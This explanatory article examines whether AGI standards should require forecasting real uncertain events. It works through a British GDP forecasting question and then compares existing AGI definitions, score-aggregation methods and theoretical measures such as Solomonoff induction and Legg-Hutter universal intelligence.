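# What an AGI Standard Should Require: Using Current Information and Weighing Uncertain Outcomes

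## What does it mean to require sound judgment about uncertain events of an AI system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls that computer scientists took up the term around the turn of the century because they were frustrated that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They have never agreed on exactly what it means. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a six-level scale, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", that grades systems on what they can do, not how they do it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that general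 intelligence exists, in machines or in people.

A definition fixes what a word means, but an examiner also needs a test: a set of tasks, the conditions for attempting them and a way of scoring the answers. An AGI standard adds a pass mark, so that two examiners with different ideas about intelligence should still reach the same verdict on the same system. The DeepMind ladder does not specify which tasks to set, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison. Under the partnership terms Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, but there is no stated test for the panel to apply. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard wonders how the panel is supposed to decide.

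One proposed requirement for an AGI standard is that a system gather varied, current and relevant information about uncertain events and use it to judge how likely each plausible outcome is. The system would have to do both at least as well as people do. "As well as people" could mean very different levels of skill, since a typical adult sets a much lower bar than a superforecaster, a person selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

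Sound judgment here means assigning a probability that fits the evidence available at the time. A single outcome gives little evidence of whether someone has done this. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 90% may have judged well even if the day turns out dry.

### One question from start to finish

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave AI systems 287 forecasting questions, all dated 1 July 2026. One was whether the first estimate of Britain's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles Britain's official figures, would publish the answer on 13 August. Forecasters call such a question resolvable because the source of the answer is named in advance.

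A forecaster needs to read the question's wording carefully before starting research. The 0.6% threshold comes from ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026), released on 14 May, and stays the same even if ONS later revises its first-quarter figure. ONS rounds growth to one decimal place, so Yes requires a published figure of at least 0.7%, which in effect means growth of at least 0.65%. The quarter was already over by 1 July, but nobody had yet calculated its growth, so a forecaster was as uncertain about it as about a future event.

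The monthly series was the most useful evidence. ONS (2026) had put growth at zero in January, 0.4% in February and 0.3% in March, and on 12 June ONS (2026) reported a fall of 0.1% in April. These figures give a starting point for estimating second-quarter growth. If January's output is set at 100, February's is 100.4 and March's is 100.7, which gives a first-quarter average of about 100.37. April's output, at 100.6, was still above that average because output had climbed through the winter. With no growth in May or June, second-quarter output would therefore have been 0.2% above the first quarter's. The accounting firm RSM UK reached the same figure in *UK GDP*. For second-quarter growth to reach 0.65%, output would have had to grow by about 0.4% in both May and June, a rate it had reached only in February in 2026.

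The headline figure in the same bulletin of 12 June, growth of 0.7% in the three months to April, could be misread as pointing to a Yes. It compares February, March and April with the three months before them, so two of its three months belong to the wrong quarter. Ben Jones, an economist at the employers' group CBI (2026), said the same day that the figure still reflected the unusually strong preceding months and that the pace was unlikely to last. Other figures were recent but irrelevant, such as the 1.7% growth in nominal GDP for the first quarter, which includes price rises.

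Other signals pointed different ways. *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (Bank of England, 2026), the minutes of a meeting that ended on 17 June, reports that staff put underlying growth at around 0.2% in the first quarter and expected about the same in the second. On 23 June, S&P Global (2026) reported an index of 49.4 from its monthly survey of company executives, where anything under 50 means shrinking output. It took its last three readings together as consistent with a flat quarter. These two sources are not fully independent, since the Bank's minutes cite S&P's May survey. The word "varied" in the requirement is there to prevent mistakes such as counting them as two separate pieces of evidence for weak growth.

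On the other hand, the surveys had recently been too pessimistic about the official figure. In the first quarter, underlying growth was 0.2%, while published growth was 0.6%. Continuum Economics' *UK GDP Review* (2026) was subtitled "GDP Upside Surprises Persist?", although its chart of the surveys indicated growing downside risks. RSM UK blamed part of April's fall on temporary causes: drivers had filled their tanks in March before prices rose, strikes had cut health output, and the war in the Middle East had led to the cancellation of motor races that employ British teams and broadcasters. Health output, at least, was due to rebound in May.

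The question resolves on the figure ONS publishes, so underlying momentum matters only as far as it shows up there. That is a reason for a forecaster to put the central guess a little above the Bank's 0.2% and to allow for a wide miss. It also helps to check how often first estimates exceed 0.6%. ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), released the day before the forecast date, lists first estimates for nine quarters, and only one, the 0.7% for early 2025, was above 0.6%. That rate, 11%, comes from a tiny sample, but it is a sensible starting point, and the April figure is a reason to go lower.

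One of several ways to get a number is to assume a bell curve centred on a guess of 0.3%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.2 percentage points. The plausible outcomes then divide as follows.

| First estimate for the second quarter | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% or lower | 11% | No |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 49% | No |
| 0.4% to 0.6% | 36% | No |
| 0.7% or higher | 4% | Yes |

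The forecast is 4%. A forecaster who had less confidence in the central guess and widened the spread to 0.25 points would say 8%, and it would be hard to call either forecast wrong. But a forecaster who said 50% would be ignoring the arithmetic, and one who said 0.1% would be ignoring how far the surveys had just missed.

On 16 July ONS (2026) put growth in May at 0.1%, which would have made the forecast easier, but a forecaster working as of 1 July must not use that figure. The August edition of ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) then gave growth of 0.4% for the quarter, so the question resolved No. According to LiveSquawk's *Strong June Helps UK Economy Post Solid Q2 Growth*, economists had expected output to fall by 0.1% in June, but it rose by 0.3%. ONS also warns that its first and final estimates differ by 0.27 points on average, in either direction, so the final figure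 for the quarter could still exceed 0.6%, but the question would stay at No because it resolves on the August release.

The result does not prove that 4% was a good forecast, because someone who had said 30% also leaned towards No. Judging which forecaster is better takes many questions and a scoring rule such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

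### Well informed and wrong, careful and out of date

A language model learns from a fixed body of text that ends at a date called the training cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and gives its cutoff as April 2026. The model alone has no information about the April fall in British output, which the ONS announced in June. Retrieval lets a model find newer information by searching the web or an archive while it works on a question. Developers also add instructions, and some average the answers of several models or several runs. A forecasting system is the model together with these additions. A model alone cannot gather information from after its cutoff, however good its judgment, so unless it is constantly retrained, only a forecasting system could meet the standard's requirement.

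Wang and colleagues asked eight models whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. The bank ended up raising it. Without search tools, the models relied on old information and put the chance of a hold at between 60% and 83%, which was reasonable given the long run of earlier holds. With search tools, they found a split vote on the rate-setting committee, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and all eight lowered their estimates to 30% or less.

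Information can also make a forecast worse. Another question was whether ISRO, India's space agency, would launch an uncrewed test flight called Gaganyaan G1 by 15 September, which it did not. No model put the probability above 40% when it could search only a news archive, but four models rose to between 50% and 75% when they had web search instead. Two of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, found a launch window relayed on social media and a more recent statement by the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. They gave too much weight to the launch window and too little to the statement.

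In other cases, it is less clear that the models showed bad judgment. All eight models put the chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend at 72% or higher, and at least one put it at 99%. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. A careful person reading the trade press would probably have leaned the same way, so the miss alone is weak evidence of bad judgment, but the 99% is more troubling. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, models applied one gold coin's long production schedule to every Trump coin, and so missed a $1 coin on a faster schedule. Their evidence was correct and current but concerned a different coin, so they misjudged its relevance as much as its weight. Wang and colleagues picked these examples from eight questions they traced in detail,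 so the examples show that such errors happen but are little evidence of how often.

A system can also be well calibrated without using current information. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. Suppose growth exceeds 0.6% in one quarter out of nine. A forecaster who answers 11% every quarter, without checking the news, is then perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a boom from a slump. The experiment produced a similar result. Developers had trained two of the models, JEV and StartLux-Decision, specifically to return calibrated probabilities. These models answered without retrieval, and over the 287 questions they did about as well as a forecaster who always says 50%.

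### Why forecasting is the usual test

Exams written for people test this requirement poorly because the answers may already be in the system's training data. Mitchell criticises the use of the bar exam and the SAT, the American college entrance test, because a good score does not distinguish a system that repeats what it has absorbed from one that can handle something new. No system can have memorised the outcome of an event that has not happened. A forecasting question also requires the system to commit to a number, and the outcome is later taken from a named source, so scoring does not depend on a judge's taste. The drawback is the wait for the outcome, which is six weeks for British GDP. Wang and colleagues avoid the wait by running their systems after the outcomes are known and restricting them to material from before 1 July, which works only if the systems see nothing from after that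 cutoff.

Prediction markets also provide human forecasts to compare with an AI system's. On a market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at four cents, the price implies a probability of about 4%. Wang and colleagues matched 54 of their questions to Polymarket contracts and used the price from just before the forecast date as the human forecast.

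Still, this is a small part of what people do when they are unsure. About half of the 287 questions concern finance or the economy, and the selection favours events that many people follow. Each question comes with a threshold, a deadline and the source that will settle it. A parent wondering whether a child's fever is serious has none of these. Neither does a manager who suspects that a supplier is in trouble. The manager's evidence is private and partly a matter of tone of voice, no agency will publish the answer on a set date, and calling the supplier may change the outcome. Noticing that there is a question is often the hard part, and forecasting tests don't measure it because they supply the questions.

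## Do existing AGI standards include this ability?

None of the best-known AGI standards requires a system to give real events probabilities that examiners then score against the outcomes. Several cover parts of this ability, such as knowing recent news, calculating with given probabilities or dropping a rule that has stopped working. Only the detailed task lists show this, because the summaries use words like "reasoning" and "knowledge", which could easily include forecasting.

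### Lists of feats

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a shared estimate, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. Each is settled when a single system can do every task on a list. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the easier list, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has the harder one.

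| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge (working out what a pronoun refers to) | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
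| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Nearly all of these tasks have a fixed answer or a visible end state. The exception is the Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. A judge could ask about yesterday's news or the odds of an interest-rate rise. But the judge decides only whether the reply seems human, and the conversation ends long before anyone knows whether the probability was any good. A system that forecast much better than people might even have to hide this to pass.

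Metaculus has a separate question on when an AI program will beat people at making Metaculus forecasts. In October 2025, the page for Barnett's question showed estimates of January 2031 for this forecasting ability and October 2033 for general AI. The comparison is rough because only 181 people had answered the forecasting question, against about 1,800 for the general AI question. Still, users evidently thought a system could out-forecast people without being general AI. By early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved earlier, to 15 April 2030, and the forecasting question was still separate from the list of feats.

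### Test batteries modelled on human cognition

Psychologists have long divided intelligence into separate abilities, and two recent standards borrow their methods. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from over a century of research on how scores on different ability tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10% of a system's score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Three of the domains are working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, literacy, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing and speed.

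The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests. One way to earn a point in science is to get the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, as roughly a fifth of candidates do. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require a score at the 90th percentile of people.

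*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, gives GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%. In August 2026, the paper's project page still listed only those two scores. They are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

This standard includes a category called Current Affairs, which is worth only 1%, and examiners leave search tools on for it. The sample questions are who the president of the United States is, whether the American economy has been in recession for the past year, whether Microsoft's market value exceeds five trillion dollars, and whether Russia and Ukraine are at war. A system with a search engine can look up most of these. An honest answer to the recession question may have to be a probability, because economists often date a recession months after it began, but the standard has no way to give credit for a probability.

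Probability is worth 2%, with 1% for school-level problems and 1% for undergraduate ones. In one undergraduate example, an airline has taken 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly turn up, and each of the other five has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The flight is overbooked if at least four of those five turn up, which has a probability of 6/32, or about 19%. Because the problem states the 50% chance and the independence, only arithmetic is left. A forecaster at a real airline would have to estimate that chance from past bookings, the weather and the day of the week, and consider whether the passengers are really independent, since some may be travelling together.

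Adaptation, worth 1%, is the closest thing to revising a belief. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the player has to notice and find the new one. A system earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 did not earn it. Someone who follows the news also has to notice when an old rule has stopped working, as forecasters had to when the Bank of Korea ended its run of decisions to leave interest rates unchanged. But the card player gets immediate, accurate feedback, while news reports arrive late and contradict one another.

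On a generous count, 4 of the 100 points relate to the proposed requirement, and a system could earn all 4 without ever giving a probability for a real event. A system can earn another 4 points by not making things up when it recalls facts, which is loosely related to knowing the limits of its knowledge. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of these 4 points.

Google DeepMind's framework includes many more of the components of this ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

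Burnell and colleagues propose testing in three stages. Examiners first give a system a wide range of tasks, preferably private ones that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what share of the sample the system beats in each of ten faculties. The proposal includes a guide to interpreting these results but sets no pass mark. A system below the human median in any faculty will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

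Many of the abilities in the framework's appendix would have helped with the question about British growth. One is inductive reasoning, which means drawing general conclusions that are probable rather than certain, as a forecaster does when counting how often past first estimates exceeded 0.6%. Another is dealing with conflicting information, such as weak surveys alongside strong official figures. The appendix also lists discarding outdated facts and judging where information came from, which helps a forecaster notice that the Bank of England's minutes drew on a survey already included in the evidence.

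No entry covers finding current evidence and combining it into a forecast. The nearest is confidence calibration, which concerns judging how likely a system's own action or answer is to be right. An examiner could use this entry to test forecasting by asking the system whether an event will happen and how sure it is. But a quiz about capital cities would also fit the entry, and a system could be well calibrated on geography while being far too confident about elections. Burnell and colleagues also say that good benchmarks are largely missing for metacognition, the faculty that includes calibration.

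Burnell and colleagues include composite faculties because a system may have the separate abilities and still fail to use them together. The same reasoning supports testing forecasting as a whole. Forecasting would fit naturally under problem solving, because they say their list of problem types is incomplete.

### Standards based on work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the usual requirement to match people, but it doesn't require a system to do all such work. The charter doesn't list occupations or specify a test. Some paid work consists largely of judging uncertain outcomes, such as pricing insurance, lending money and deciding how much stock to order. A system that was poor at all of it could still qualify if it outperformed humans at enough other work.

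A system can also displace a worker for reasons unrelated to its judgment, such as being cheaper or easier to run at scale (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*). Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

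In his newsletter at the start of 2026, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a more concrete test based on work. In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work for either an AI system or a skilled professional. Whichever is being tested gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The work might be training as a call-centre operator, then taking real calls with feedback. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person would. Its developers can't prepare it for particular questions because the judge chooses the tasks.

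The test conditions suit the proposed requirement well, because the system can look up current information and has to change its behaviour as feedback arrives. But the test covers forecasting only if the judge sets a forecasting task, and the judge can include only a few events, all of which must resolve within days.

### Prediction in earlier proposals

Some older proposals include prediction, at least in name. Prediction is central to the mathematical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, although nobody can compute the measure exactly. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) describes six tests by the AI researcher Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy. In one of them, the New Phenomenon Prediction test, a machine has to produce a new prediction from a well-defined scientific theory, much as Einstein did when he used general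 relativity to work out how far the Sun should bend starlight.

That is a demanding test of reasoning, but it leaves out most of what a forecaster does. The examiner supplies the theory, so the machine doesn't have to search for evidence or decide which of several reports to believe. It also doesn't have to say how likely its prediction is to come true. Forecasters of British growth had no theory that would give them the answer, only a lot of partial evidence.

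Mikhaylovskiy's Business Creation test, in which a machine has to start a successful company, comes closer to measuring this ability in some ways. A founder has to judge uncertain demand using current information and act on it. But the company's success is a single outcome that depends heavily on luck. McPherson objects to such tests because each covers one task, returns only a pass or a fail, and usually depends on human judges. A score over several hundred forecasting questions addresses two of these objections, because it puts systems on a scale and no judge has to assess the answers once the questions are fixed. It would still cover only one kind of task, which is a reason to make it part of a wider standard.

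### Could competent examiners agree on a result?

Aguilera Briones devised DAF-AGI, a framework for checking whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute. It grades each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. One is whether the definition yields "a test whose outcome competent parties would agree on". The others are whether it builds in breadth, whether it states what role a system's autonomy plays, how precisely it specifies the human comparison, and whether results stay comparable over time. A separate, ungraded audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules.

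| Definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Yardstick | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| ARC-AGI, puzzles that test how efficiently a system learns new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

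The choice of definition can change the verdict on the same system. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several definitions, the claim that AI is already general because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim could succeed under the first definition in the table, if one accepted the choice of tasks, but it failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' standard and under ARC-AGI. On DeepMind's levels, the systems rated "Emerging", well short of what most people mean by AGI. The claim could not be settled under the charter without evidence that AI could replace workers across the economy.

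The "high" grade for Hendrycks and colleagues' test seems generous. Many of their items have a clear threshold, but people score others by hand from a few examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different scorers to reach their own estimates. Aguilera Briones notes that a test long used on people may measure something else in a machine. The grades are also one person's work, and nobody has checked whether another person would give the same ones.

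Among the other standards, Barnett's question on Metaculus has numerical thresholds for knowledge and programming, but a confident, credible statement by a system's developers can resolve it, and they have an interest in the answer. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark, so examiners using their method could agree that a system beats, for example, 60% of people at reasoning and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Under Ng's test, two judges acting in good faith could set different work and reach opposite results.

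Under the proposed forecasting requirement, two examiners who use the same questions, named sources and fixed scoring rule should calculate the same score. The requirement therefore meets the first criterion better than most tasks in existing standards. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify which people a system has to match. Stability is also difficult, because questions expire once their outcomes are known, and questions from a quiet month may be easier than those from a crisis. Examiners can reduce that problem by having people and systems answer the same questions at the same time. To address autonomy, the requirement would have to state whether the system must find its own evidence or may receive a prepared file.

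### Should one weak ability sink a system?

If an AGI standard included forecasting, a system that forecast poorly but did well at everything else could still pass, depending on how the standard combined the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for their ten domains, which amounts to taking an average, but they warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

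Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that punish such gaps. They all come from one formula, the generalised mean. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

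A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of 90⁹ × 10, is about 72. Its harmonic mean is 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50. In the harmonic mean, the weak domain adds 0.1 to the denominator, as much as the other nine combined.

| Mean | p | Nine domains at 90, one at 10 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 82 | 58 |
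| Geometric | 0 | 72 | 16 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 50 | 0 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10 | 0 |

The GPT-5 figures use Hendrycks and colleagues' domain scores, although Fourati gives the arithmetic mean as 58, one point above their published total. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single one. GPT-5 then scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7, while the imaginary system with one weak domain would score about 70.

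GPT-5's low score depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero whatever its other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If the replacement were 1 point out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16. No practical difference between 0 and 1 on a memory test could justify such a gap. The stricter means are good for showing that a system is uneven, but they measure its distance from AGI poorly when one of its scores is near zero.

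An ability's weight can affect the overall score as much as the choice of mean. Suppose a system scores 10 on forecasting and 90 on everything else. If forecasting is one of ten equally weighted domains, the arithmetic mean is 82. If forecasting is worth only 1% of the total, like Current Affairs, the harmonic mean is still 83, even though it penalizes low scores more heavily.

The choice of mean doesn't affect which systems pass under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule. Their pass mark is 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain, whichever mean is used. Every domain is therefore a requirement for passing, even though totals below 100% are averages. The choice of mean can affect which systems pass only if a standard has a lower pass mark.

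The case for must-pass requirements is that abilities depend on one another. A system that cannot remember yesterday's work will fail at any job lasting a week, however well it reasons. Burnell and colleagues similarly hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence.

But people's abilities are uneven too. Although people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, even if every pair of ten abilities had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed bell curves, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would be. So most people would fail a standard that required beating the median in every faculty. Testing errors add to the problem. If each of ten independent tests wrongly failed a competent system 5% of the time, about 40% of competent systems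 would fail at least one.

A standard can set a minimum score for each ability and a higher one for the average. Barnett's question does this for MMLU, requiring at least 75% in every subject and 90% overall. For forecasting, the minimum could be well below a superforecaster's level and still exclude a system that ignores the news or treats every rumour as certain. Such a minimum is fair only if poor forecasting makes a system fail at other things a general intelligence should be able to do. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty they list to matter in real work, but say researchers still have to show how much each one does.

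## Is predicting uncertain events necessary for general intelligence, or sufficient?

If good forecasting is necessary for general intelligence, a system that forecasts badly cannot be an AGI, so it is easy to defend requiring a minimum level of forecasting skill. If good forecasting is sufficient, a standard needs no other test. Researchers who consider prediction central to intelligence argue mostly from mathematics and theories of the brain. They usually use "prediction" to mean something broader than estimating the probability of events in next month's news, and much of the disagreement is due to this difference in meaning.

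### A predictor that considers every explanation

Intelligence tests often ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a way of calculating probabilities. Solomonoff induction has five steps:

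1. Write everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s, called x.
2. Go through every possible program for one general-purpose computer and keep those whose output begins with x. Each is a possible explanation of the data. (Ignore programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one.)
3. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight.
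4. Add up the weights. The total is M(x).
5. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Suppose x is 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, so its next digit is 0. The other is 14 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program gets 16 times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. If the next digit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and later predictions depend only on the longer one.

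Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see Solomonoff induction as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Occam's advice to keep the simplest. It keeps all the theories that fit but gives simpler ones more weight.

If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, the probabilities the method gives to the wrong digit are guaranteed to add up to no more than about 693 (1,000 times the natural logarithm of 2), however long the sequence runs. Those probabilities must therefore eventually shrink toward zero. A similar limit applies to partly random sequences, provided some program can calculate the true probabilities. For a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the forecast would settle at 70%, as a forecasting test requires.

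No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything useful, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance, so a computer can never finish the second step. It can get closer to M(x) by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it is. Large language models are one candidate for a practical version. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies the theory to these systems, which learn by predicting the next word of a text.

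The guarantee is also of little use for judging a short test. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. Wang and colleagues asked 287 questions, and any realistic description of the British economy would take far more than 287 bits.

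### From prediction to a score for intelligence

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", so they added actions and rewards. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action, with probabilities that depend on the history.
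- V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Σ means adding up over every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward stays within the limit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

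A toy version needs only two environments, both adapted from the paper. In the alternation game, the agent presses up or down and wins a round by switching from its previous choice. In the coin game, it guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads. Winning every round of a game earns a total reward of 1. If the shortest programs for the alternation and coin games are 3 and 5 bits long, the games' weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

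| Agent | Reward in alternation game | Reward in coin game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, and always guesses one head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Chooses at random in both | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| Never alternates, and always guesses one head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The last agent plays the coin game as well as possible, yet it scores below an agent that acts at random, because the simpler game counts four times as much. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score for much the same reason. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others.

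The formula has no term for prediction. Prediction affects the score only through V, because an agent has to work out which actions earn reward. When two fair coins are tossed, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent guessing the number of heads should guess one. If each coin landed heads 80% of the time, two heads would come up 64% of the time, and an agent that noticed the bias should guess two. At 60%, one head is still the most likely result (48%, against 36% for two), so an agent that wrongly believed the coins were fair would still make the best guess. A forecasting test would penalise that error, but an inaccuracy doesn't affect Υ if it leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

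AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It uses Solomonoff's weights to predict the results of each course of action, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction combined with optimal decision-making, which would make prediction one of two ingredients. Legg and Hutter criticise tests in which the subject only continues a series, because succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They also describe an environment where prediction is useless because it is extremely hard to predict but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

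K cannot be computed, so neither can Υ. Legg and Hutter proposed testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) later conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition was "not straightforward".

Even an exact value of Υ would be weak evidence of how well an agent forecasts world events. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the ones at or below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. An agent could therefore be hopeless at anything as complicated as a national economy and lose almost none of its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but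 rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. There is no obvious reason why the environments with the shortest programs should be the ones an AI system meets most often.

The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter expected it to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but Leike and Hutter proved that it can push AIXI's score close to the minimum and the score of any computable set of rules close to the maximum. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Their proof uses a machine whose weights favour a world that behaves normally while the agent follows an arbitrary set of rules, but never gives any more reward once the agent breaks them.

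Solomonoff's predictor is less sensitive to the choice of machine, since switching machines changes its number of errors by at most a constant. It sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it can recover from a bad start, whereas an agent that never tries an action never finds out that the action was harmless. The mathematics therefore supports treating prediction as a universal skill better than it supports measuring intelligence with a single score.

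### Adding the ability to benefit

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that researchers could apply to both people and machines. Chen judges candidates by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition should stay close to the everyday meaning of the word, use exact terms, be fruitful for science and be simple, with simplicity counting least. Chen judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test the definition and whether the results carry over to real life. For example, defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and easy to test, but it has nothing to do with the word's everyday meaning.

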